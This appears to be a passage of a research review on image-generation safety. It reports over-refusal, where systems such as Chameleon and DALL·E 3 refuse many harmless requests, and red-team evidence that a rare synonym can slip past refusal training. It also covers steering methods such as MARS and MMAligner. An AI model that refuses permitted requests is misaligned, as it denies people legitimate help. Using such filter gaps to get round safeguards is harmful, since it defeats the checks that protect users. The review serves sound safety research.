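The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 no longer include an over-refusal rate. OpenAI writes that it has moved towards measuring "real harmful-output risk", and every prompt in its main tests is an attempt to get a forbidden picture, so outsiders can't tell whether the newer systems refuse fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o did. The share of blocked prompts fell slightly from Images 2.0 to 2.5, which is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't just make the filters stricter.

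The missing figure matters because so many people use the system. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that it produces 4 billion images a week. If the 0.7% rate of wrongful refusals from GPT-4o's realistic test still held, the system would refuse roughly 28 million acceptable images a week.

OpenAI compares its image and text safeguards directly on one subject. It tested the Images 2.0 monitor on 772 pictures that fell under its biological safety policy, and found recall (the share of forbidden items caught) and precision (the share of blocks that were correct) comparable to those of its text filters. OpenAI gives no figures for either measure, but the result suggests that an image filter doesn't have to be worse than a text filter when the developer builds both for the same risk.

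### Which harmless pictures do generators refuse?

The OVERT benchmark provides the independent evidence on over-refusal that the recent system cards lack, though for older systems. Cheng and colleagues took harmless questions that look risky to a chat model, such as questions with alarming words, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into image requests. For violence and discrimination, where the original questions were too mild or too strange, Gemini wrote new requests. Gemini then filtered out any requests that seemed harmful. People checked 100 requests per category and found that over 92% of those Gemini had passed as harmless were harmless.

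Next, the researchers kept only requests that Chameleon-7B, an open model from Meta, often refused. This left 4,600 harmless requests in nine categories, from which they drew 1,800 for the main test. Gemini also rewrote these into harmful versions, of which 1,785 remained after filtering.

The table shows average results for the systems in the study. "Handled safely" means the system refused or drew something that at least two of three AI judges rated harmless. The last two columns come from applying the threshold model to the refusal rates.

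| System | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | Harmful handled safely | Separation *d* | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 0.2 | 2.1 |

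(An API is an interface through which developers' own programs use a model. Imagen 3 is Google's, and FLUX1.1-Pro comes from the German company Black Forest Labs.)

ChatGPT refused half of the harmless requests in this benchmark, not half of all ordinary requests. The benchmark consists of requests that had already fooled another model, and it pairs each harmless request with a harmful one that closely resembles it, so systems are likely to have trouble telling the two apart. Some refusals may also have been correct. On the supposedly harmless copyright requests, the judges found harmful content in 16.5% to 24.5% of cases for every system except ChatGPT, which refused many of those requests.

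Cheng and colleagues find a strong trade-off between safety and over-refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean that ranking the results by safety or by over-refusal gives the same order). They plot each system once for each of four broad subjects and fit a curve through the points. But most filters refuse both harmful and harmless requests about some subjects, such as sex, which would produce a correlation even if no system had to give up safety to become more useful.

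The five averages in the table have a rank correlation of only 0.7, which drops to 0.4 if Stable Diffusion, which refuses almost nothing, is left out. DALL·E 3 through the API was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX and also less likely to refuse harmless requests. A developer with a poor filter can therefore reduce both kinds of error.

### Different filters make different mistakes

The five systems refused harmless requests about illegal activities most often, at an average rate of 47.7%, followed by those about sexual content at 41.6% and violence at 33.9%. Refusal rates varied widely between systems.

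FLUX refused 86.5% of harmless requests involving violence but only 3.0% of those involving copyright or information about organisations. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its filter, which examines only the finished picture. Blood is easy to see in a picture, even in a harmless scene, but a breach of privacy often isn't, because whether a portrait or document exposes someone depends on who that person is. As a result, FLUX let through 90% of the harmful requests about individuals' privacy.

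DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT made nearly the opposite mistakes. It refused 88% of harmless requests involving individuals' privacy and 91% of those about public information on organisations, but only 34% of those involving violence. A check on the text can detect a name or a reference to private records, and may do so even when the person is fictional or the information is public.

An experiment with reworded prompts supports this explanation. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini make harmless requests about illegal activities sound less alarming. Refusals fell from 74.0% to 3.0% for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and from 48.0% to 2.0% for Imagen 3, so both systems had apparently been reacting mostly to the wording. FLUX's refusals fell less, from 72.5% to 46.0%. For sexual content, rewording reduced Imagen 3's refusals only from 68.0% to 50.5%, perhaps because its image filter still blocked the resulting images.

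Rewording is a poor solution, because only 44.0% of the rewritten requests about illegal activities and 66.2% of those about sexual content kept their original meaning. Many users would have received a picture of something they did not ask for.

FLUX and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT both refused harmless requests about illegal activities more often than harmful ones, which looks like a failure to tell the two apart. FLUX refused 72.5% of the harmless requests and 58.4% of the harmful ones. One system refused a video-game scene about planning heroin-smuggling routes but accepted a realistic scene of smugglers planning routes at a map. Part of the problem may be that the realistic scene was labelled harmful. It could come from any crime film and would hardly help a smuggler, and OpenAI's rules give fiction a good deal of freedom. If many of the "harmful" requests are like this, the filters separated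 harmful from harmless requests better than the refusal rates suggest.

More recent tests don't show how much of this remains, because Ma and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal in the newer Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5.

### The same model behind two doors

DALL·E 3 refused almost three times as many harmless requests in ChatGPT as through the API. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same filters in both places and set them more strictly for the general public. In the threshold model, though, a stricter setting would leave the separation at 1.1, and ChatGPT would have refused about 87% of the harmful requests rather than the 76.3% it did refuse.

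The chat model is a plausible reason for the shortfall because it adds another layer of refusals in ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-4o tests show that such a layer can sharply increase over-refusal while doing less to stop violations. The comparison is limited because the researchers tested only about 100 requests per category in ChatGPT and told DALL·E 3 not to rewrite the prompts, which removed one of its normal safeguards.

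The API is sometimes stricter than ChatGPT. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the API blocks pictures that ChatGPT will make. The developer had asked gpt-image-2, with moderation set to "low", for a non-sexual scene of two girls in gothic make-up leading a television aerobics class. The API returned an error that listed the stage of the block as "output" and the category as "sexual", so the system had drawn something before the last check rejected it. ChatGPT produced a picture from the same text.

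This is one complaint, and another developer in the thread who uses only the API hadn't had the problem. The word "girls" may also have made the filter more cautious, in case the picture seemed to show minors. ChatGPT could have reworded the request, drawn a milder picture by chance or applied a different threshold. Still, the error message shows how a harmless-sounding request can pass every check on its words and fail because of how the generator happened to draw it. This can't happen with a chat model that refuses based on the request alone.

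## Does building text and images into one model remove the difference?

In Qwen-Image, one component processes the request and passes only a summary of it to the component that generates the image. Unified multimodal models integrate these two steps more closely. In Janus-Pro, for example, the same network writes text, including any refusal, and predicts the image tokens. Training such a model on text to refuse certain requests might therefore also lead it to refuse to generate the corresponding images.

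The results so far are mostly disappointing. Lee and colleagues found a safety gap between pictures and text in nearly all unified models. Open unified models also tend to write more harmful text than the language models they started from, and some have no way to refuse a request for a picture.

### How much safety survives from the backbone?

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, tested 16 language, vision-language and unified models on Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark of 2,939 harmful requests. The requests cover seven tasks: writing text, generating a picture, editing a picture, and answering four kinds of question about a picture. The harm in these questions lies in the picture, the words, both, or only their combination.

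An AI judge checks each output for two kinds of safety, and the output counts as safe only if it passes both checks. *Contextual safety* is the safety of the output given what the user wanted. "Open the panel and disconnect the red wire" is ordinary advice, but not if the panel belongs to high-voltage equipment. *Intrinsic safety* is the safety of the output alone, so a gory description of wounds can fail even if the user only asked what a photograph of a medical rescue shows. The judge agreed with human annotators about 94% of the time on each check.

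The table shows results for 630 harmful written requests. All five models derive from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and "harmful" means harmful in context.

| Model | Type | Refused | Harmful | Safe on both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Language model | 27.3% | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Vision-language | 23.7% | 1.0% | 98.7% |
| Show-o2 | Unified | 51.9% | 9.7% | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Unified | 30.8% | 25.7% | 66.0% |
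| Bagel | Unified | 16.2% | 46.3% | 51.4% |

The three unified models share a backbone but lost 9, 32 and 47 percentage points of safety, so the loss depends heavily on how the developers trained each model. A larger backbone didn't reduce the loss. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Tar fell 9 points from its own backbone, compared with 32 for Tar-7B.

Bagel lost the most safety but the least general ability. It scored 7 points below its backbone on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Tar-7B and Show-o2 each fell by 24. General damage to the language model is therefore a poor explanation for Bagel's harmful answers. Tar-7B and Show-o2 might even look less safe if they were more capable.

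### The first word of the answer

A refusal usually starts in a recognisable way, perhaps with "Sorry" or "I can't", so the first token gives an early sign of what a model will do. Peng and colleagues measured how Qwen2.5-7B, Tar-7B and Bagel distributed probability over possible first tokens for 630 harmful written requests. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, then

refusal mass = Σ *p*ᵢ, added up over tokens that typically open a refusal

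entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, added up over all tokens

Entropy is low when a model strongly favours one token and high when it spreads its probability over many.

| Model | Refusal mass | Probability of the likeliest token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.942 | 0.971 | 0.097 |
| Tar-7B | 0.173 | 0.857 | 0.537 |
| Bagel | 0.0000178 | 0.287 | 2.880 |

These requests contain no pictures, so difficulty processing images can't explain the change. Peng and colleagues suggest that learning to generate more varied output may interfere with the precision that refusals need. Tar-7B doesn't fit that idea well, because its first-token probabilities are almost as concentrated as its backbone's, but usually on a token that doesn't begin a refusal.

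The refusal mass is also a poor guide to how often the models refuse. Bagel's refusal mass of 0.0000178 implies almost no refusals, but it refused 16.2% of the written requests in the main test, or about 100. Its refusals must mostly open with words that the measure leaves out. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 27.3% of requests despite a refusal mass of 0.942. Perhaps some of its responses opened like refusals but became harmless answers, or the judge labelled some refusals as merely safe.

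The experiment shows that retraining changed how these models begin their answers to harmful requests, but the rise in harmful text from 1.9% to 46.3% is better evidence of the size of the safety loss.

### Is unification to blame, or missing safety training?

Peng and colleagues call the loss "unification-induced safety degradation", but they define unification broadly, to include changes to the architecture, training data, training objective and weights. They also note that current unified models generally get no safety training after unification, and they don't attribute the loss to any one factor.

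Their results for models based on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model help separate the two explanations. They compare Janus-Pro with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, a safety-trained vision-language model, and treat the difference as a sign that unification may reduce safety. But Janus-Pro started from the "Base" version of the language model, which comes before chat and safety training, so it had little safety training to lose. DeepSeek-VL-Base is a fairer comparison because it also lacks safety training but can't generate images. The table shows the share of safe answers.

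| Model | Draws | Safety-trained | Harmful written request | Harmful picture, harmless question | Harmless picture, harmful question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-Base | No | No | 64.8% | 33.4% | 61.0% |
| Janus-Pro | Yes | No | 63.5% | 32.3% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | No | Yes | 97.8% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

In the first two tests, Janus-Pro is almost exactly as safe as DeepSeek-VL-Base, which can't draw, and both are far less safe than the chat version. In the third, Janus-Pro is 15 points worse than DeepSeek-VL-Base, so learning to draw may itself make a model less safe. Differences in training data could also explain the gap.

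The Qwen results need a different explanation, because those unified models started from a backbone with safety training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows that a model can learn to process images and still be safe in text, at least when its developers include safety training. Visual instruction tuning without safety training made LLaMA-2 Chat much less safe, as described earlier. The missing experiment is to give Bagel the same safety training as Qwen2.5-VL and measure how much of the 47-point loss remains.

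Meta's Chameleon is the only open unified model in the test with explicit safety training. It gave safe answers to 99.8% of the written requests and about 99% of the visual questions, but it seems to have achieved this by refusing almost everything that came with a picture. It refused 93% of the questions in which neither the picture nor the words were harmful alone, while no other model refused more than 13.4% of them. On MMBench, an ordinary test of visual understanding, it scored 24.5%, about the same as guessing among four options.

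Chameleon therefore shows that a unified model can learn to refuse, but not that it can learn when refusing is appropriate. Peng and colleagues had no access to its image generation, so they could not test whether its caution extends to the images it produces.

### No refusals, but safer pictures

The eight open unified models that could draw refused none of the 390 harmful requests for pictures. For at least two of them, Janus-Pro and Harmon, the reason is how the software produces images. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson et al., 2025) explains that Janus-Pro's standard image mode supplies the token that starts a picture, so the model cannot choose to refuse. Harmon always outputs an image in its drawing mode.

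Surprisingly, Bagel was still safer when generating images than on some text tasks. It responded safely to 63.59% of image requests, but to only 38.55% of questions that paired a harmless image with harmful text. It refused none of the image requests, so the higher score must come from the images it generated.

Weak drawing ability probably explains much of this. Across the eight open models, the safe rate for pictures correlates at −0.88 with the score on T2I-CompBench, which tests how well a model follows complex drawing instructions. JanusFlow, the weakest at following instructions, had the highest safe rate for pictures (76.2%) and the lowest for written requests (16.2%). Editing follows the same pattern. Tar-7B's edits were safe 85.2% of the time, compared with 52.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, even though Gemini refused 35.8% of the requests and Tar-7B refused none. But Tar-7B scored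 33.5 on a general editing test, against Gemini's 84.45, so many of its "safe" edits were probably failed edits.

The two sets of requests also cover different risks. The picture requests leave out biased opinions and dishonest behaviour, and contain 30 examples of each of the other 13 kinds of harm. If we give those 13 kinds equal weight in the visual questions too, Bagel's safe rate on them rises from 38.6% to 42.5%. That accounts for only about 4 of the 25 points between the two scores, though the individual requests may also differ in difficulty.

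Bagel's results for particular risks fit the earlier distinction between harm by instruction and harm by depiction. For illegal activities, it was safe on 63% of picture requests but only 7% of visual questions, perhaps because a drawing of a crime rarely explains how to commit it. For self-harm, where the picture itself can be harmful, it was safe on 20% of picture requests and 57% of visual questions. It was also safe on 90% of requests for pictures of identity documents, but that may be because it can't draw them convincingly.

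The choice of judge matters even more. Peng and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge for their main results, then repeated part of the evaluation with the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. The table shows the percentage of outputs that each judge labelled harmful in context.

| Model | Text, small judge | Text, large judge | Pictures, small judge | Pictures, large judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 46.3 | 49.0 | 20.7 | 39.9 |
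| Janus-Pro | 33.8 | 36.8 | 19.4 | 40.4 |
| Tar-7B | 25.7 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.8 | 1.4 | 19.1 | 43.2 |

With the small judge, all three open models do better on pictures than on text. With the large one, only Bagel does, and its advantage shrinks from 26 points to 9. Peng and colleagues say this difference between judges means their main results may slightly underestimate some risks, but the harmful rate for pictures roughly doubles when the large judge replaces the small one.

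The human labels suggest that the small judge is more accurate, since it matched them on 92.3% of a sample of picture outputs. The two judges disagreed on at least 25% of these models' pictures. If the small judge was wrong on only about 8% of them, the large judge must have been wrong on at least 17%. The large judge may be too strict, so it remains uncertain whether the open models are safer when producing text or pictures.

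Gemini's safety gap between text and images doesn't depend on the judge. Peng and colleagues' comparison is also fairer than UniSAFE's in one respect, because they used the same Gemini model for both kinds of output. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was safe on 99.0% of requests for text and 66.9% of requests for images. It refused 67.6% of the text requests but only 22.3% of the image requests. The requests differ between the two tasks, and Google's filters may have contributed to the refusals, but a loss of text safety can't have caused this gap.

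### Knowing what to draw without being able to describe it

Giving a unified model the option to refuse a drawing request may not be enough. The model also has to connect the image it is about to generate with what it has learned to refuse. Aerni and colleagues have evidence that this connection can be missing even when the same weights produce both text and images.

Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in writing. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, while the descriptions failed about 45%. For example, the model described Harry Potter as holding a wand on a poster where he holds a sword. The researchers call this *modal aphasia*, after the loss of language that can follow a brain injury.

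Outsiders can't tell how many separate networks ChatGPT-5 uses, so the team repeated the experiment with Janus-Pro and Harmon. They trained the models to draw 600 invented people from their names alone, changing only the weights of the language backbone. The models learned to draw the right eye colour, hair and accessories, but did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same features, even though what they had learned was in the backbone.

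To test what this means for safety, Aerni and colleagues used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They trained Janus-Pro in two stages, again changing only the backbone:

- In the first stage, the model learned to draw feet in response to "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten search results on Google.
- In the second, it learned to refuse 110 requests that mentioned feet in ordinary words or deliberate misspellings, and to accept 110 harmless requests.

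The second stage represented a developer who didn't know that the rare name existed. It also let the model answer with either a written refusal or the token that starts an image.

After training, the model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word, 24% of those that used the rare name, and none of the requests for other things. The refusal training changed when the model would draw feet but did not remove its ability to draw them. When the team forced it into image mode, it still produced recognisable feet for both names.

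The 24% is an average of three training runs that differed only in their random seed. Two of the resulting models never refused the rare name, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. The refusal can therefore carry over to a name that wasn't in the refusal training, but in this experiment whether it did depended on the random seed. A developer who didn't know about the rare name couldn't check whether their model refused it.

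It is less clear that modal aphasia is the cause. A text-only model might also fail to refuse a synonym if it had been trained to refuse on only 110 examples that used the usual word. Researchers could test this by asking the trained models in writing what "secondary balance units" are. If the models answered correctly and still drew feet, the problem would be narrow refusal training rather than a failure to connect words with pictures. Either way, a filter that examines the finished picture could catch the feet whatever the user called them, which is one reason to keep such filters on unified models.

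### When better understanding means more unsafe pictures

Unified models may also produce more unsafe pictures because they understand more requests. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five unified models with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version. Each model made ten pictures for each of 1,184 prompts likely to produce sexual, violent, hateful, disturbing or political images, 82,880 pictures in all. The researchers switched off outside filters and labelled the pictures with OpenAI's moderation tool.

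The unified models generally produced more unsafe pictures than the Stable Diffusion models. On a set of long, detailed prompts, the rate was 28.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0% for Turbo. Among the unified models, it ranged from 30.0% for TokenFlow to 61.3% for Janus-Pro.

Leng and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models often turned complicated prompts into garbled shapes or a picture of the prompt's own words. They counted these pictures for 50 prompts from the internet forum 4chan and for harmless versions of the same prompts.

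| Model | Damaged, unsafe prompts | Damaged, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| The five unified models | 0% to 4.5% | 0% to 5.5% |

The diffusion models produced damaged pictures about as often on harmless prompts as on unsafe ones, so the damage wasn't a form of caution. But the moderation tool labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe, which made the diffusion models look safer.

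If *u* is the share of pictures that are unsafe and *d* the share that are damaged, and damaged pictures always count as safe, then

unsafe share of the intact pictures = *u* / (1 − *d*)

Leng and colleagues give unsafe rates for all 500 of their 4chan prompts after an additional filter. The correction raises the rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 2.7% to 13.5%, close to Bagel's 15.1%, but raises Turbo's only from 1.4% to 4.1%. Damaged pictures could thus explain most of the gap with Bagel for Large, but not for Turbo. The correction is probably too large for both, because the team chose the 50 prompts partly for their complicated language.

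Chinese versions of the long prompts showed even more clearly that a model can appear safe because it fails to follow instructions. Neither diffusion model produced any unsafe pictures, because neither seemed to understand the prompts. Janus-Pro's unsafe rate was 19.7%, down from 61.3% in English, so its understanding of Chinese was probably limited too.

The overall ranking is less certain than these examples suggest. A second classifier flagged 31.3% of Janus's images for the long prompts as unsafe, fewer than for either version of Stable Diffusion (38.3% and 33.7%), though it agreed with human labels 73.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% for the first classifier. FLUX.1-schnell, another diffusion model, had an unsafe rate of 49.0% on a set of shorter prompts, higher than Janus or TokenFlow. Diffusion itself does not protect against unsafe output either. Qwen-Image also uses diffusion,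 yet it did badly on UniSAFE's requests for images, perhaps because the vision-language model inside it understands them well.

Leng and colleagues also considered whether unified models make prompts worse by adding unpleasant details before they draw. They asked three of the models to rephrase the long prompts and measured the toxicity of the wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Toxicity fell from 0.368 to 0.247 for Bagel, 0.210 for Janus and 0.117 for Janus-Pro. The models don't normally write out a rephrasing before drawing, so this is only indirect evidence. But Janus-Pro, which toned the prompts down the most in writing, drew the most unsafe pictures from them.

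## What narrows the difference, and at what cost?

Newer releases often narrow the safety gap between text and image requests, though sometimes only because they handle the safer type of request less safely than before. Researchers have also narrowed the gap deliberately, by retraining models or adjusting their activations while they run. Some of these methods make models refuse far more harmful image requests. Fewer figures exist for harmless requests, where the reported increases in refusals range from under one percentage point to more than forty.

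### Eight releases from four developers

In a two-phase study from February 2026, professional red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, wrote 363 text-only prompts and a matching version of each with a picture. The same prompts went to two model releases from each of four developers, and annotators rated every answer on a five-point scale of harm. The table shows the share of ratings above "not at all harmful".

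| Earlier → later release | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

(The study's main text has lower first-round figures for GPT-4o and Claude, but the changes it reports match the ones here.)

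The gap almost disappeared in three families and grew from 2 points to 10 in Mistral's Pixtral. Only Qwen closed it mainly by improving on its weaker side. GPT closed it mostly by getting worse with pictures, and Claude got worse with both text and pictures. Text-only prompts were more effective than prompts with pictures against five of the eight models, so a picture doesn't always make a harmful request more likely to succeed.

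GPT's decline depends on which ratings count as harmful. Many of GPT-5's ratings were only "mildly harmful", which the scale defines as minor or negligible. If we count only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse, GPT's overall rate falls from 15.2% to 12.7%, while Claude's still rises from 5.7% to 8.2%.

Stock refusals also fell from 62.8% of the ratings for GPT-4o to 0.4% for GPT-5, which fits OpenAI's move from hard refusals to safe completions. A model that tries to help with part of a harmful request has more chances to say something mildly harmful. But the two rounds used different groups of annotators, so differences in how they applied the scale could explain some of the drift. All the prompts were adversarial, so the study doesn't show whether the newer models became more useful for harmless requests.

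### Three generations of Qwen

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares generations of the Qwen series using 100,440 harmful picture-text pairs in ten languages. The harm is mainly in the picture in about half of the pairs, and in the text in the rest, where the picture is related but harmless. The table shows attack success rates for English and Chinese. The first three rows average the smaller models of each generation, which have 2 to 8 billion parameters.

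| Model | Harm mainly in the picture | Harm in the words | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.8% | 49.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.4% | 23.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.3% | 14.3% | – |

Between Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, the rate fell by 44 points for harmful words and by 17 for harmful pictures. The gap closed because the models improved more on harmful words, and in the 32-billion-parameter model harmful pictures became the greater weakness. Gemini 3 has a similar gap, at 24.7% for harmful pictures and 14.7% for harmful words. In the other eight languages, harmful words were still the greater weakness for both Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3, perhaps because developers have less safety training data in those languages.

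These figures compare two kinds of image request, not image requests with text-only requests. In a separate check on three other models, harmful written requests in English and Chinese succeeded 19.1% of the time alone and 43.8% with the related picture. The judge's instructions have a place for a question and an answer but not for a picture, so it may have missed some harmful answers when the harm was mainly in the picture. The trend within each column is therefore more reliable than the difference between columns.

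The low refusal rates for harmless requests may reflect a test that is too easy. Shi and colleagues took harmless questions that sound dangerous from two text benchmarks and added generated pictures. On CSR-Bench's harmless but alarming pairs, described earlier, Qwen3-VL-8B answered normally far less often than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some of the newer generation's progress on harmful requests probably comes from refusing more readily.

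### What Google's plus and minus signs mean

Google reports text safety, image-to-text safety and unjustified refusals separately, but gives each only as a change from an earlier model. The figures below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

| Automated test | Gemini 3 Flash compared with 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with 3 Pro |
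|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | −3.1% | +0.10% |
| Image-to-text safety | −2.3% | −0.33% |
| Unjustified refusals | −10.4% | −0.08% |

A minus sign in the two safety rows almost certainly means fewer violations, although both cards describe the scores as changes "in performance", which could suggest the opposite. Google writes that Gemini 3 Flash outperforms its predecessor on safety, which would make no sense if the two large negative numbers were losses. The cards also label positive safety scores "non-egregious", as one would a small increase in violations. The 3.1 Pro card defines a plus as an improvement only for tone and for following instructions.

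The meaning of the 10.4-point drop in the score for unjustified refusals is less certain. The row's name suggests that Gemini 3 Flash made fewer of them, but the description refers to the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", and a lower score for an ability would be worse. If the score measures that ability, Gemini 3 Flash became safer by refusing many more harmless requests. It seems more likely that the score counts refusals, since Google describes unjustified refusals as staying low. In that case, the model reduced both kinds of error, for text and for pictures.

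Neither card gives starting rates, so we can't tell how large the gap between text and images is. We can infer only that Gemini 3 Flash improved by a similar amount on both, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

### Bringing pictures closer to words

Yang and colleagues' method, ReGap, tries to reduce the modality gap before it can affect refusals. It acts while developers are training the connector between the image encoder and the backbone. For each picture with a caption, it adds a penalty based on the distance between the image vectors *v*ᵢ and the text vectors *t*ⱼ:

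penalty = (1/*mn*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖*v*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ‖²

Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of image and text vectors. The connector then learns to minimise

total loss = caption loss + *α* × penalty

The researchers choose *α* early in training so that the two terms are about equally large, then keep it fixed. Visual instruction tuning follows as usual, and no step uses safety data.

ReGap lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average rate of unsafe answers across seven test sets from 50.4% to 44.8%. The model's text-only backbone, Vicuna-7B, gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of the written versions, so ReGap removed about 15% of the difference between the two models. The rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0% on harmful prompts with related photographs, but only from 59.0% to 58.8% on FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the picture as writing.

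The average for MiniGPT-4 fell much further, from 54.4% to 30.1%. That result is weaker evidence because the researchers had only part of its training data, and the model couldn't follow the instructions in two of the benchmarks. They did check its remaining answers by hand and found them reasonable.

General ability hardly changed. The mean of LLaVA's ten ability scores fell from 47.1 to 46.5, though the published averages are 49.6 and 48.5, which don't match the individual scores. There is no comparable figure for refusals of harmless requests. ReGap doesn't train the model on examples of refusal, so it seems unlikely to teach crude rules such as refusing every alarming picture. But it could make the backbone's existing over-refusal apply more strongly to pictures.

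ReGap is good evidence that the modality gap (the distance between pictures and words) causes some of the safety loss, because safety improved when the researchers changed the gap. But most of the loss remained. Combining ReGap with an image encoder trained to resist small changes in a picture lowered the average to 33.5%, compared with 44.2% for the encoder alone. Their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects, so the gap is probably only one of several problems.

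### Re-centring before refusing

MARS, a method from D'Incà and colleagues, changes the model's activations as it starts to answer, without changing its weights. It builds on their finding that images share a component that points towards refusal.

The researchers compute a refusal direction *r* from 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions. They also compute the average activation *m* for 128 plain, randomly coloured pictures. For a new request with activation *a*, MARS subtracts *m* and checks which way the result points:

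if (*a* − *m*) · *r* > 0, then *a*′ = *a* + *ρr*

otherwise, *a*′ = *a*

The length of the push, *ρ*, is the distance from *a* − *m* to the average activation for harmful text or the average for harmless text, whichever is nearer. MARS uses text and the coloured pictures to choose which layer to change, so it needs no harmful images.

In effect, MARS sets a new threshold at zero. The refusal score determines whether a request gets a push but not how large the push is, so a request scoring just above zero can get a large push while one scoring just below gets none.

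In the main test, five models were asked to caption safe and unsafe pictures. Because the harm was only in the picture, visual leakage can't have inflated the results of this text-based method.

| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused without re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 99.2% |
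| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 5.3% |

Re-centring is the main reason MARS raises few false alarms on safe pictures. For Qwen3-VL, it seems to work mainly by raising the threshold. In the threshold model from earlier, re-centring raises *c* from 1.0 to 2.0, while the separation *d* falls slightly, from 3.1 to 2.8. This is what one would expect from removing a constant offset.

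For InternVL 3.5, re-centring also raises the separation from 0.3 to 1.8. Removing a constant offset from the refusal score can't do this by itself. One possible reason for the increase is that re-centring also changes the length of the push. Without re-centring, the push may be so large that it disrupts the model's answers to both safe and unsafe pictures.

Safe pictures are a mild test of over-refusal, because few of them look alarming. The captioning test also did not reveal a large drop in accuracy for Qwen3.5, which refused only 0.6% of safe pictures but fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU, a test of questions about pictures from many academic subjects. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as "modest over-refusal", which understates the loss of a quarter of the model's correct answers. The other four models kept their scores.

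MARS also raised refusal rates for harmful requests about videos, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. These results suggest that much of what a model learned about refusing text remains available for pictures and video. They don't show that every failure comes from an offset, since a strong enough push towards refusal can make a model refuse whatever caused the original failure.

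Some of these refusals may also be undesirable, because a developer's rules may well allow a model to describe an unsafe picture. MARS may therefore produce more over-refusal than the table shows.

### Moving harmful requests across the boundary

Zhang and colleagues make a more permanent change with their method, MMAligner. They first find a refusal direction *r* from written requests. Then they push the activations of 20 harmless image requests along it until the model refuses each one, and take the median distance as the boundary *τ*. If *m*ₛ is the average activation for harmless image requests, the position of a new request relative to the boundary is

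*δ* = (*a* − *m*ₛ) · *r* − *τ*

A positive *δ* puts the request on the refusal side. The researchers fine-tune a small set of added weights on 200 pairs of text and image requests. For harmful image requests, training reduces a weighted sum of

log(1 + *e*^(−*δ*)) and max(0, *δ*)²

The first term moves the request across the boundary, and the second stops it from going much further. Training alternates between steps that use these terms and steps that keep the activations of harmless image requests close to their original values.

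The four models originally refused between 25% and 61% of the harmful image requests in MM-SafetyBench. With the method, they refused between 99% and 100%. Refusal rates were also at least 96.8% on two test collections that the researchers hadn't used for training.

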